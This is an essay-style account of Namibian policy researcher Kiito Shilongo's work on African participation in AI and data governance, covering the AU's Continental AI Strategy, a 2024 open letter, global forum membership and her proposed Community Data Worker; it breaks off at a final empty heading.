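# Kiito Shilongo on African participation in global AI governance

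## Shilongo's work and Africa's place in the bodies that make AI rules

Kristophina (Kiito) Shilongo is a Namibian technology policy researcher who studies how people in African countries can take part in writing the rules for data and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of her published work concerns the African Union (AU), the organisation of 55 African states. She argues for meaningful participation, which means having enough notice, information and influence to change a decision. UN advisers and campaign groups raise a similar issue about the international bodies that make AI rules, where African governments have often had no seat.

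### Research and fellowships

Shilongo has a bachelor's degree in communications from the Namibia University of Science and Technology and a master's in data and society from the London School of Economics. She was a research associate at Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town, where she worked to bring questions of data justice and climate justice into African AI policy, according to *Kristophina Shilongo*, a short profile from Connected by Data. She appears to be the first author of UNESCO's *Landscape Study of AI Policies and Use in Southern Africa* (2022), a survey of nine countries. It was meant to show that AI was already in use across the region and to counter the view that it was too early to discuss AI ethics there.

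In 2023 she joined the Mozilla Foundation, the American non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as a senior fellow in technology policy. Her 2023–2024 project, as the foundation describes it, examined how local people take part in conservation decisions in Namibia, Mozambique and South Africa, and whether AI governance could copy any of the arrangements. According to Connected by Data, she started from the premise that poor and historically excluded communities suffer most when data systems fail. She also thought that comparing AI with an older sector could earn public trust by showing that policymakers care about what a rule will do and are not just answering a demand for rules. During the fellowship, Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues searched the laws and policies of twelve African countries for provisions that officials could already apply to AI (*Responsible artificial intelligence in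 Africa*, 2024).

Her second fellowship, from 2025, is closer to practical politics. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Kristophina Shilongo*, the project supports African civil society organisations (non-governmental, non-commercial groups, such as those working on digital rights or media freedom) in carrying out two AU policies, the Data Policy Framework and the Continental AI Strategy. She plans to publish research that governments can use when drafting data laws, set up public input "nodes" through which these groups could influence policy, and give technical help during open consultations. She also writes a newsletter, *From The Margin*, on technology, power and justice. As of November 2025, her most recent recorded post is Mozilla Fellow.

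### How the AU makes policy

The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, drafts most AU policy. A specialised technical committee of ministers responsible for the subject examines the draft, which then goes to the Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers. The Assembly of heads of state ranks above all three.

The Continental AI Strategy moved through this system in about five months. In February 2024 the Executive Council told the Commission to speed up its work, communications ministers endorsed the text in June, and the Executive Council adopted it in Accra on 18–19 July. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, building capabilities (electricity, computing power, data, skills), reducing risks, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and beyond. These are divided into fifteen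 areas of action, and the fourteenth is to accelerate African participation in global AI governance, so African ministers evidently thought there was too little of it.

Member states do not have to carry out the strategy. Shilongo, the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) and the feminist technology group Pollicy stressed this in MISA's *Open Letter to the AU Heads of State and Government* (2024). The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022, which guides governments on national data laws and on sharing data across borders, is also non-binding.

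Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that includes AI, by consensus at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024. They promised two new UN bodies: an international scientific panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation", and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested parties. The UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts, had recommended both in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*, published three days earlier.

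### Membership

The same experts counted which countries had joined which international AI efforts. They took seven efforts outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–24)
- the ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
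- the G7's Hiroshima process (2023)
- the declaration of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the second summit, in Seoul (2024)

The G7 members were party to every item on the list, while 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none.

| UN regional group | States party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| African | 48 of 54 | 89% |
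| Asia-Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western European and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

(The African group has 54 members and the AU 55, because the Sahrawi Republic belongs to the AU but not to the UN.)

Six African countries were the exceptions. Egypt adheres to the OECD AI principles, South Africa belongs to the G20 and Senegal to the Global Partnership on AI, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration.

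People usually cite this striking figure when they say that the world makes AI rules without Africa, but it depends heavily on which efforts the UN AI Advisory Body counted. Two of the seven belong to the G7 and the G20, which most countries, including European ones, cannot join. The body left out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all of UNESCO's member states adopted, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. It also left out regional efforts, including the AU's own strategy. If it had counted any of the UN texts, almost no African states would have been outside every effort. The pattern also extends beyond Africa, since most of Asia and Latin America was outside too.

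The UN experts did not count a country as involved merely because it belonged to the EU or the AU. The G20 made the AU a permanent member in September 2023, which gave every African government an indirect seat. If that seat counts for each AU member, no African state is now outside the G20's work on AI. Under the UN rule, South Africa is still the only one inside. I would not give the indirect seat much weight on its own, because 55 governments share it and have to agree on a position before anyone can speak from it.

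Elsewhere, membership has changed little since the 2024 count. No African country belongs to the OECD or the G7. Kenya was the only African country among the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 to compare ways of testing advanced models. The main change has been at the UN, where every African state has a vote.

### Presence in the room

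African attendance has grown a good deal since Bletchley, where three of the 28 countries were African. The AU Commission and several African states signed the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. The next summit, held in India in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, presents this summit as proof that such meetings can focus on the concerns of poorer countries after years of marginalising them. On 20 February, an African panel discussed what safe and trusted AI would mean for the continent. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told the panel that a bad outcome would be systems that create dependency and build no local capacity.

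South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025 and set up a high-level task force on AI, data governance and innovation. Research ICT Africa, Shilongo's former employer, was a knowledge partner to the presidency, and the institute's founding director was a technical adviser to the task force, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alison Gillwald*. These roles brought the institute about as close to the drafting of AI rules as an African research institute can get. But the presidency lasted only a year, and the United States stayed away from the leaders' summit in Johannesburg that November.

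African governments have also convened meetings of their own. At the Global AI Summit on Africa, in Kigali in April 2025, they launched an Africa Declaration on AI. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Responsible AI is a Strategic Imperative for Africa*, its aims include making the continent a global leader in ethical and inclusive AI adoption. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa*, an account by participants, praises the shared commitments but notes that African countries differ widely in their use of AI and in their priorities. The summit shows African governments taking an active part in AI governance, although it gave them no vote on G7 or OECD decisions.

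The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel in February 2026, for three years. The UN reported that the United States asked for a recorded vote. At least five members come from African countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists experts from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, and Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names an Ethiopian, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse.

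A member's nationality is a rough guide to whose experience they bring. Tadesse is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC 2026) announced that three appointments, possibly including Tadesse's, went to research partners of a programme it runs with the British foreign ministry. None of this makes the members less able or less independent, but counting them by nationality does not measure how much African institutions shape the panel's work.

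The panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Who is Training the Workforce on AI Competency?* (Obiudo, 2026), published in a Namibian newspaper, called the meeting a genuine shift. African groups could submit their views beforehand. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted experts across the continent for its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, and two coalitions of Global South organisations made submissions in April.

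In a joint statement published in July by CIPESA (2026), an East and Southern African digital rights organisation, the coalitions complained that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water to the AI economy "without the voice and power" to shape it, and that the many summits on AI governance had failed to deal with this. The statement is advocacy, and it came out before the Dialogue had produced anything. But the coalitions had taken part in the official consultation, so their complaint was about what participation had achieved.

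### Influence on the text

Influence on the wording is much harder to establish, because negotiators seldom publish who proposed which sentence. The best evidence comes from the Global Digital Compact, where Zambia and Sweden jointly led the negotiations and so managed the successive drafts. African governments had also prepared for those talks. A consultation in Cape Town in July 2023 led to a declaration with input from 32 states, according to IGF's *Digital Governance in Africa* (2024), and the African Union Commission drew up the *African Digital Compact* to help member states negotiate.

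Kenya also led governments at the UN Environment Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI in December 2025, as Orwongo reported in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (2026). Morocco co-hosted an informal UN group on AI for sustainable development with the United States, and Zambia co-hosted one on capacity-building with China, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Both African states partnered with a great power, which makes it difficult to tell whose agenda prevailed.

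The result on funding was weaker. The UN AI Advisory Body had proposed a global fund to help pay for computing power, data and testing tools, and the AU, in its strategy, asks development partners for similar help. In the Compact, governments only asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that take the proposal into account. Many other countries also had an interest in the fund, and the final text does not show who resisted it, so this was not clearly an African defeat. Still, a co-leader of the talks has limited power, because they have to find wording that everyone will accept.

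The OECD is a clearer case of Africans being consulted on rules they did not write. Its officials gathered African experience for a policy toolkit at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, and the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) gives serious attention to the gaps in infrastructure and institutional capacity that affect which rules are workable. But the toolkit is for putting the OECD's existing AI principles into practice. African participants could influence its advice on how to apply those principles, which other governments had agreed about seven years earlier.

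The case for making AI rules in small clubs is that a few governments with similar laws can agree faster than all 193 UN member states, and that the countries where the largest AI companies are based have the most direct power over those companies. The UN AI Advisory Body responds that people should have a say over technology that affects them. It also argues that gaps in the rules' coverage invite a race to the bottom and make it harder to respond to incidents that cross borders. I think this second, practical argument is harder for defenders of small clubs to dismiss.

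Giving more countries a vote would not remove the difference in power, though. The same experts found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country.

### What Shilongo has said about these forums

Shilongo's own remarks on global forums are brief and concern the UN. In an August 2024 essay written with Pollicy and MISA, Shilongo (2024) called the upcoming Summit of the Future a chance to discuss what effective global cooperation looks like. The three noted that the draft Global Digital Compact listed principles such as inclusion, equity and human rights, and said these required collaboration "in which all participants are heard and their agency is respected". No known talk, article or newsletter issue of hers addresses the G7, the G20, the AI summits, the safety institutes, the UN panel or the Global Dialogue. The OECD appears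 only in her co-written work, as a source of definitions and principles.

Shilongo's writing bears on the AU's seat in the G20, though she does not discuss it. The seat gives ministers and the Commission a voice. Whether it gives anyone else a voice depends on how those officials consult people at home. In *Tech Governance in Africa will Grapple with the Same Old Problems*, Shilongo credits the AU with real efforts at such consultation but finds them insufficient.

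## Participation in African AI policy and the 2024 open letter

Shilongo's complaint about consultation rests mainly on the Continental AI Strategy. In April 2024, the AU Commission gave the public about a week to comment on it. Together with MISA and Pollicy, she raised the issue in an open letter to African leaders and, a few weeks later, in an essay. The essay contains most of the argument and is much more critical than the letter.

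### How the AU wrote the strategy

African communications ministers called for a working group on AI in 2019, and the group, chaired by Egypt, first met in February 2021, according to *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025). By 2022 the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, was also drafting a strategy, and it was unclear whether the two efforts were connected.

In February 2024, the Executive Council told the Commission to speed up and also asked for the African Digital Compact in time for the UN summit that September.

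The Commission then held four online sessions between 19 and 24 April, on the benefits of AI, its risks, the capabilities Africa needs, and cooperation. Each had a thirty-minute panel and an hour for questions and comments, according to the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024). People outside the panels therefore had about four hours in total to speak. They could also send written comments through online forms until 25 April.

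Some of them learned of the consultation very late. A UNESCO adviser emailed a Kenyan technology policy list at 8:45 p.m. on 18 April to say that the sessions were "starting tomorrow" (Gachungi (2024), in *AU AI continental Strategy Online Consultations*). Anyone who first heard from that email had until 1 p.m. the next day to prepare for the session on risks.

Ministers endorsed the strategy at an online meeting on 11–13 June, less than seven weeks after the forms closed.

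### The letter

Shilongo, Irene Mwendwa of Pollicy and Tabani Moyo of MISA produced the open letter, which is dated 22 July 2024. Close to 45 organisations and individuals signed it. They had three demands:

- Heads of state should "participate fully" in the next AU Assembly, to discuss and adopt the strategy and the African Digital Compact.
- The Commission's chairperson should stress to member states how important it is to carry out the AU Data Policy Framework.
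- The Commission and AUDA-NEPAD should set up better "pipelines" for partnerships with civil society organisations and African communities.

The African Union's *Decisions* (2024) record that the Executive Council endorsed both documents at its session of 18–19 July. The AU commissioner in charge told reporters on the 19th that the vote had taken place the day before. According to CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024), the leaders' gathering that followed was a coordination meeting, not an ordinary session of the Assembly. Because the strategy had already been adopted, the first demand, for a debate among heads of state, no longer had an obvious place in the process.

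Neither the letter nor the essay mentions the July decision, although the essay refers once to the "adopted" strategy. Ghana's state news agency had already reported the decision on 19 July (Arthur-Mensah, in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*). It is embarrassing that a letter about AU procedure came out after the decision. But if specialists who had followed the strategy for months lost track of it, that is also some evidence that the AU's process is hard to follow.

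The AU had not replied when the essay came out that August, and no later reply is publicly known.

The signatories praised the AU's "visionary leadership" and did not complain about the April consultation. In their first demand, they asked for presidents and prime ministers to participate. They mentioned public participation only in the third demand, and in general terms. Shilongo later described the letter as an effort to let more African voices shape AI policy, but that description fits the essay better than the letter.

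### The argument for public participation

Shilongo, Pollicy and MISA argue that the people affected by AI policy should help make it. Their legal argument is that the AU's founding treaty lists "popular participation" among the organisation's objectives. Their practical argument is that sharing the benefits of AI fairly while limiting its risks requires the cooperation of as many people as possible. The legal argument is harder for the AU to reject, because its member states accepted that objective when they joined. However, the quoted clause only states an objective and does not set a minimum notice period or require officials to answer comments.

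They argue that a few days' notice does not allow real participation, particularly when African institutions and experts are already short of capacity. Many signatories took part in April anyway, and MISA sent written comments, because they thought staying out would be worse. The short notice therefore did not exclude organised groups with policy staff, but it was presumably much harder on a union or a village association that would have had to consult its members first. The three also compare the process with the AU's 2021 consultation on the Data Policy Framework, which was almost as short but in which the Commission at least gave the public a framework to comment on.

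Shilongo and her co-writers do not think the speed of AI justifies the rush, because the AU also hurried its data policy in 2021, which suggests that it habitually rushes. Yilma and Wodajo have better evidence for this. By their account, the AU made little visible progress for years and began work in earnest only when the UN summit was approaching. They call the process "rushed and opaque".

The same two scholars also give the best reason for the AU's timing. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then the Commission's chairperson, told the Executive Council that the strategy and the compact would "serve as advocacy instruments" in the UN negotiations. Those ended in September 2024, so a strategy finished in October would have come too late. The AU did have a real deadline, but it had left itself very little time to meet it.

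Only two international organisations, Mozilla and Tech Global Institute, offered to support the letter or contacted its producers. In the last part of their argument, Shilongo, Pollicy and MISA asked whether "parallel processes" were going on elsewhere, and whether African participation depended on somebody else setting the agenda. The lack of interest from foreign organisations is weak evidence for this suspicion, since they may have been busy or on holiday in July.

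Sources outside the essay provide better evidence. UNESCO gave the Commission technical support with the strategy and helped circulate the invitations. Drafters of the strategy attended a meeting with the OECD in March 2024, a month before the public sessions. International partners were also due to fund 58.1% of the AU's total 2025 budget and 77.5% of its programme budget. African governments seem to share the worry, because in the same set of decisions they told the Commission to ensure that partners' money fits the Union's priorities and to give them a list of all staff paid by partners.

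This shows that foreign organisations had money and access, but it does not show that they decided what went into the strategy. Most of the contributors the African Union thanks in it are from AU bodies, regional African organisations and member states. Yilma and Wodajo find that much of the text follows Western concepts, but governments can borrow ideas without outside pressure.

This last step is unnecessary to the argument. If affected people should have a say and a week is too short for most of them, the Commission should have published a draft and allowed more time, regardless of who was paying.

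### Objections

Shilongo partly accepts the objection that the AU consulted far more widely than the April sessions suggest. She calls the process behind an earlier AU white paper on AI "perhaps the best example" of the organisation's efforts, with a long consultation period and help from a high-level panel on emerging technologies. That white paper, AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), names more than twenty AI researchers and technologists who worked on it with the panel. Two of them, Chinasa Okolo and Michael Zimba, later signed the open letter, Okolo as a consulting expert on the continental strategy.

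The AU did include people from outside government, but they were specialists, and giving expert advice is different from having a say as a member of the public. It is also unclear how much of the white paper remained in the strategy that ministers endorsed.

Delay also has drawbacks, and missing the UN summit was one. Another is that African governments without continental guidance tend to copy European laws, which Yilma and Wodajo say has already happened with data protection and cybercrime. These are good reasons for a fixed deadline, but they don't explain why the comment forms had to close on 25 April. If the Commission had kept them open until mid-May, it would still have had almost four weeks before the ministers met.

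A more awkward objection is that the signatories were not the public either. They were a fairly broad group that included women's and youth groups, unionised content moderators and organisations from French-speaking Africa, but nobody elected them, and some were close to the organisers. The copy MISA published has about forty names, including two Pollicy staff members, and Mozilla and one of its employees both signed. The essay concedes that people without internet access were largely missing.

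Some signatories urged heads of state to adopt a strategy they had not read, including several who had asked the producers for a copy. Shilongo, Pollicy and MISA, to their credit, admit this and take responsibility for "further normalising the lack of transparency" in AU policymaking. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what informed Africans thought of the strategy. At most, it shows that many groups wanted to be involved.

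Mozilla, an American organisation, awarded Shilongo's fellowships, signed the letter and published the essay. If foreign funding is a reason to ask who sets the AU's agenda, it is also a reason to ask who set this campaign's. There is no sign that Mozilla chose the demands, and no clear sign that UNESCO dictated the strategy. A fair critic would ask who paid for each document and who had the final say over its text.

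### Shilongo's proposals for African institutions

Shilongo has proposed five ways to involve more Africans in AI policymaking, some with Pollicy and MISA and some on her own. The proposals differ widely in how close they would bring participants to making decisions.

| Proposal | Who would act | Power over policy |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships between the AU and civil society | AU Commission and AUDA-NEPAD | Could change drafts; ministers still decide |
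| Public input "nodes" | Shilongo and civil society organisations | Persuasion, unless officials agree to use them |
| Public deliberations | Shilongo and colleagues, with members of the public | Advice, unless officials commit to respond |
| Campaign to ratify the AU's data protection convention | Pan-African Parliament | Can lobby; each state decides whether to ratify |
| UN Summit of the Future | Governments, with civil society lobbying them | Governments agree the text |

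Partnerships with the Commission are the most direct route, because the Commission writes the drafts. But the signatories did not say what a "pipeline" would consist of. They did not ask for a minimum comment period, early publication of drafts or a duty for officials to explain why they had rejected a suggestion. Without such rules, the AU could hold another six days of sessions and describe them as a partnership. The signatories also passed over the AU's existing channel, the Economic, Social and Cultural Council, through which civil society organisations advise the Union. Two people from that council contributed to the strategy. The council's 2025 budget was $2.4 million, out of $608 million for the AU as a whole, so a new channel might well end up just as weak.

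The "nodes" are part of Shilongo's current fellowship project, and she has published little about how they would work. They would be most useful if they fed into an official process. One candidate is the Citizen Engagement Platform, which the Innovation for Policy Foundation has been developing with AUDA-NEPAD, according to PAIRS (2025), a network of researchers and practitioners who study public participation in AI.

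Public deliberations could answer the objection that organised groups are not the public. Shilongo wrote at the start of 2025 that she and colleagues had begun to think about how to design them. That March, speakers at a webinar she convened discussed the related idea of a global citizens' assembly that would collect views from local ones. Obia (2025), in *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*, suggests that African countries and the continent as a whole could have their own versions. Organisers of such assemblies often choose members by lot, which brings in people who would never answer an online consultation. Choosing members this way is expensive, especially across 55 countries and many more languages, and governments can ignore the result.

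The Pan-African Parliament, an AU body, had decided to send missions to countries that had not ratified the AU's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data. Shilongo, Pollicy and MISA urged development partners to support this campaign because AI depends on data and the campaign could unite separate efforts on AI governance. This is the only one of the five proposals aimed at binding law. The Parliament is a weak body to rely on. The AU's Executive Council acknowledged in July 2024 that "recurring governance and operational issues" were hindering the Parliament's work, and the Parliament had $771,800 for all its programmes in 2025.

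The Executive Council had already asked member states to have their diplomats argue for the African Digital Compact at the UN summit. An African organisation that wanted to change the UN text therefore had to persuade its own government first, so it still depended on consultation at home.

### The 2025 forecast and what followed

In a set of predictions by Mozilla fellows, Shilongo wrote that AI policymaking in Africa in 2025 would "actually be participatory". She expected the AU, its member states and their funders to become more inclusive, because the problems AI raises are at once economic, cultural and political and need many kinds of people to solve them. The piece reads more like encouragement than a forecast, since it explains why governments should consult more but gives little reason to expect that they would.

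The first big test was the Kigali summit that April. More than 1,000 people from nearly 100 countries attended, according to Pollicy's *Beyond the Global AI Summit on Africa*. But Shilongo pointed out at her webinar, three days before the summit opened, that it was invitation-only and mainly for companies and regulators. The Kenyan technology company Qhala, the government alliance Smart Africa and a Rwandan technology centre coordinated the summit's declaration, and the Gates Foundation supported the launch (TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa’s AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025)). More than fifty countries reportedly contributed to the declaration, which ministers and officials signed.

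Civil society made some gains. In the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments backed an Africa AI Council that would draw on experts from civil society as well as government, business and universities. Civil society groups also attended an AI dialogue that the AU held in May 2025, with participants from over 40 African countries (African Union, 2025). Neither gain was what Shilongo had predicted. Obia describes a scale of participation, devised by the British innovation charity Nesta, that rises from consultation through contribution and collaboration to co-design. Most of what the AU and the summit offered in 2025 belongs at the lowest level, consultation.

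After Kigali, a group of organisations published a joint call asking African leaders and the summit's co-chairs for decent AI jobs, meaningful public participation in AI governance, and money for participatory AI development. CIPESA's *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025) reports 25 signatories and names the organisations behind the call, including Mozilla, Pollicy and MISA.

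CIPESA does not mention Shilongo, but the call came out of her webinar. The Social Science Research Council's *PAIRSx Africa 2026* (2026) traces an open statement with the same three priorities to that event. The six listed speakers came from CIPESA, Pollicy, Niyel, the Innovation for Policy Foundation, a content moderators' group and a Namibian university, and all six appear to be among those behind the call. Mozilla hosted the webinar on its Zoom account and MISA advertised it. Shilongo therefore helped start the process that led to the call, though no public record establishes that she drafted or signed it.

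By 2026 the organisers of the next meeting in the series were writing that what the AU and African governments call participation is often "merely consultations or validation meetings", where officials ask for opinions on decisions they have already made. This is nearly the opposite of what Shilongo forecast, though the organisers share her goal. Their criticism is general, and nobody appears to have checked systematically whether public comments changed any African AI policy in 2025 or 2026.

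They had planned to meet in Lusaka on 4 May 2026, the day before the opening there of RightsCon, an international digital rights conference that more than 2,600 people were due to attend in person. Zambia's government called off RightsCon a few days beforehand, telling the organisers in a letter that it needed more information about the topics and "full alignment with Zambia's national values". Access Now, the host, wrote in *A statement to our community* (2026) that Chinese diplomats had objected to Taiwanese participants, and that Zambian officials wanted it to exclude them and restrict some subjects. Access Now refused. It is unclear whether the smaller meeting on African participation went ahead.

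## Data extraction and community control of data

Shilongo wants ordinary people to have a say over data as well as policy. Her main proposal is for communities to have their own representative on data matters, an idea she takes partly from the committees that manage wildlife in rural Namibia. She wrote the proposal for Namibia, her own country, which had no general data protection law in 2023 and still appears to have none.

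### What data extraction is

Data extraction means taking data from people or communities who have little say in its use and little share in its value. A clinic that records a patient's weight to treat her is just collecting data, since she knows the purpose and benefits from it. If the clinic sold thousands of records to a drug company without telling the patients, that would be extraction. It might not breach anyone's privacy if the clinic first removed the names, so that the company could not tell who the patients were. A clerk who leaked a diagnosis to a patient's employer would breach the patient's privacy without extracting anything of value. If the drug company paid people very little to label the records, their complaint would be about work, not their own data.

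These wrongs often occur together, but they need different remedies. Better security prevents leaks and labour law can raise pay, but neither gives the patients a share of their records' value.

In a June 2023 essay, Shilongo urged Africans to "fend off data colonialism from richer countries", without defining the term. That October, Shilongo (2023) wrote in *Journalism* that companies train AI systems on people's personal information without their consent. She also mentioned reports that companies had exploited Kenyan data annotators, the workers who label examples for AI systems. This second complaint is about labour rather than data extraction, so a law giving Kenyans full control of their personal data would not change the annotators' wages.

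Shilongo's most detailed example is the Namibian phone operator MTC, which announced in January 2023 that customers would have to pass a biometric check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, to buy its services. It had earlier defended collecting such data as protection against identity theft. The communications regulator had directed that biometrics should not be mandatory for registering SIM cards, and MTC publicly refused to comply. Shilongo accepts that companies may guard against fraud, but argues that consent means little when the service is essential and there are few other providers. She also warns that companies could pass such data to foreign firms, which might then undercut local competitors, though she gives no evidence that MTC passed on any data.

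In the same essay, she argues that privacy means different things in different societies and that Africans should therefore define it for themselves. She wants each country's law to fit its circumstances while upholding human rights, so a government could not justify surveillance by appealing to an African idea of privacy. She doesn't say what an African definition would contain, except that it should protect communities as well as individuals.

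### The Community Data Worker

The Ministry of Information and Communication Technology's *Draft Data Protection Bill* (2022) would create a supervisory authority and make some misuse of personal data an offence. Fines would go to the authority. Shilongo objected that harmed people and communities would have no legal recourse, and asked how they would learn that the harm was not inevitable.

The draft bill offers a little more than her criticism suggests. Any person could complain to the authority, which could investigate, mediate or try to arrange a settlement that could presumably include money. But the part on enforcement contains no right to compensation. The bill also defines a data subject as a living individual, so a community has no claim of its own. The authority could drop a complaint because the complainant lacked "a sufficient personal interest", which might rule out complaints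 made on behalf of a village.

Shilongo proposes a Community Data Worker. She adapts the idea from J. Nathan Matias's proposal for "community technology workers," modeled on community health workers, and from Namibia's conservancies. A 1996 amendment to the country's conservation law lets the residents of an area form a conservancy, manage its wildlife and share the income through an elected committee. She says the committees also tell members about their rights and how to seek redress.

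The data worker would have similar duties:

- answer people's questions about their data and who controls it
- represent the community in dealings with the authorities
- seek redress for damage caused by organisations that hold or process data, including AI developers
- help the supervisory authority monitor compliance from the public's point of view

She wanted people to have a representative because most cannot be expected to master the rules on data or notice every infringement. She also wanted the bill to connect the supervisory authority with the information commissioner, an office due to be set up under Namibia's 2022 Access to Information Act. That law compels public and private institutions to release some information in the public interest. A worker could then presumably find out through the commissioner what a company was doing and complain about it to the supervisory authority.

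### An illustration

Suppose 300 people in a village in northern Namibia record themselves speaking Rukwangali for a university. The university puts the recordings online for anyone to use. A foreign company downloads them, trains a speech-recognition model and sells it to banks. Mozilla Foundation's *New report* (2023) describes how communities in East Africa helped build similar public voice collections in Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda.

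A speaker could complain under the draft bill if the company had no valid consent, but might have no grounds to do so if everyone had signed a form permitting any use. Each person's recordings are also worth very little alone, whereas the 300 speakers together could have asked for a fee, or for free use of the software at the local clinic.

A Community Data Worker would have read the form before anyone signed it and could have asked the university to forbid commercial use without a new agreement. Once the product was on sale, the worker could request information about it, complain to the authority, try to negotiate with the company and report back to the village. The work before signing matters most, because the company already has a copy of the data by the time the product appears.

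### How well the wildlife comparison holds up

Conservancy committees can bargain because the law gives conservancies rights over wildlife within a fixed boundary. A hunting company that wants to use those rights has to deal with the committee. Shilongo borrows the committee's role as a representative but does not propose an equivalent right over data. Without such a right, her worker would be more like a legal adviser, who would help people who would otherwise never complain but would not by that alone bring them a share of the profits.

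Data is also harder to guard than wildlife because any number of companies can copy the same recording, whereas an animal can be hunted only once. Rukwangali has speakers in many villages and across the border in Angola, so if one village asked for too much, the company could record speakers in another.

Shilongo concedes that it is not "clear-cut" who belongs to a "data community", and mentions India's difficulties in governing non-personal data. Neighbours in a village can at least hold a meeting. Borrowers whom a bank's software rates as risky also have a common interest, but they don't know one another and could hardly elect representatives.

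The conservancies' own record is mixed. Community Conservation Namibia reports that in 2021, 54 of 81 conservancies distributed benefits to members or invested in community projects, and 48 of 81 covered their operating costs from their own income. The pandemic had cut tourism, so a normal year might look better. Women made up a third of committee members but chaired only 9 of 84 conservancies.

Those figures do not show which households received the benefits. *Local governance institutions, CBNRM and benefit sharing systems* found that local institutions had not developed adequate ways of sharing the benefits, but it drew on interviews in only two conservancies in 2011, so it cannot show how the whole system works now. Still, a local elite could probably capture a single data worker more easily than a committee, and a company could offer the worker a job. Shilongo does not explain who would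 choose, pay or dismiss this person. Elections and published agreements would be the obvious safeguards.

Funding is another difficulty, because data workers would have no income from hunting or tourism. Fines under the draft bill could pay for some of them, but the authority would lose that money. Shilongo argues that Namibia's small population, about 2.5 million, makes oversight easier. Fewer workers would be needed, but a foreign company also loses little by leaving Namibian languages out of its products.

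Existing institutions can still be a source of ideas. Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) describes a paper that draws lessons for AI governance from community savings associations, which already have local legitimacy. But savings associations, like conservancies, control something that members can withhold.

### What ordinary data law achieved in Kenya

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scanned people's irises in return for a digital identity and cryptocurrency. More than 350,000 Kenyans signed up, each receiving tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Five Kenyan organisations took the companies behind Worldcoin to court.

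They won in May 2025. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), a judge of the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had failed to assess the risks properly and had sent data abroad unlawfully. She also found that they had not obtained valid consent, because people drawn in by tokens and given little information about the risks had not consented freely. She banned further collection on those terms and gave the companies seven days to erase the scans under the data commissioner's supervision. RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling* reports that the commissioner's office later said they had done so.

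This is a strong result for ordinary data law, which made foreign companies delete the data without relying on any special right for communities. The executive director of Katiba Institute, which led the case, complained that the world treats Africans as "an extractable data source" and called the deletion a big step.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though, because Worldcoin had agents in Kenya who could receive court papers and its lawyers took part in the case. A company that downloads recordings from another continent may have nobody in the country. Namibia's draft bill covers the processing of Namibians' data abroad, but the authority would still have to find a way to enforce it.

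The Kenyan ruling also came almost four years after collection began, and nearly three years after the commissioner first told the companies to restrict it. They continued anyway, much as MTC did in Namibia. The court awarded no compensation, which the organisations do not appear to have sought. It ordered the companies to destroy the scans, but its orders do not mention any software the companies might have improved by using the scans. The organisations also asked the court to compel official guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, which was the request closest to addressing extraction. The judge declined because the commissioner's office was already working on the matter and had explained that the law needed amending.

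The case supports Shilongo in one respect, because somebody had to act for hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom probably did not know they had a claim. Kenya's law allows only data subjects to complain to the commissioner, so the organisations had to go to court, where the constitution permits cases in the public interest. Namibia's draft, by contrast, lets anyone complain. An exception to its personal-interest clause would let a community representative use that right safely.

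### Namibia's bill since 2023

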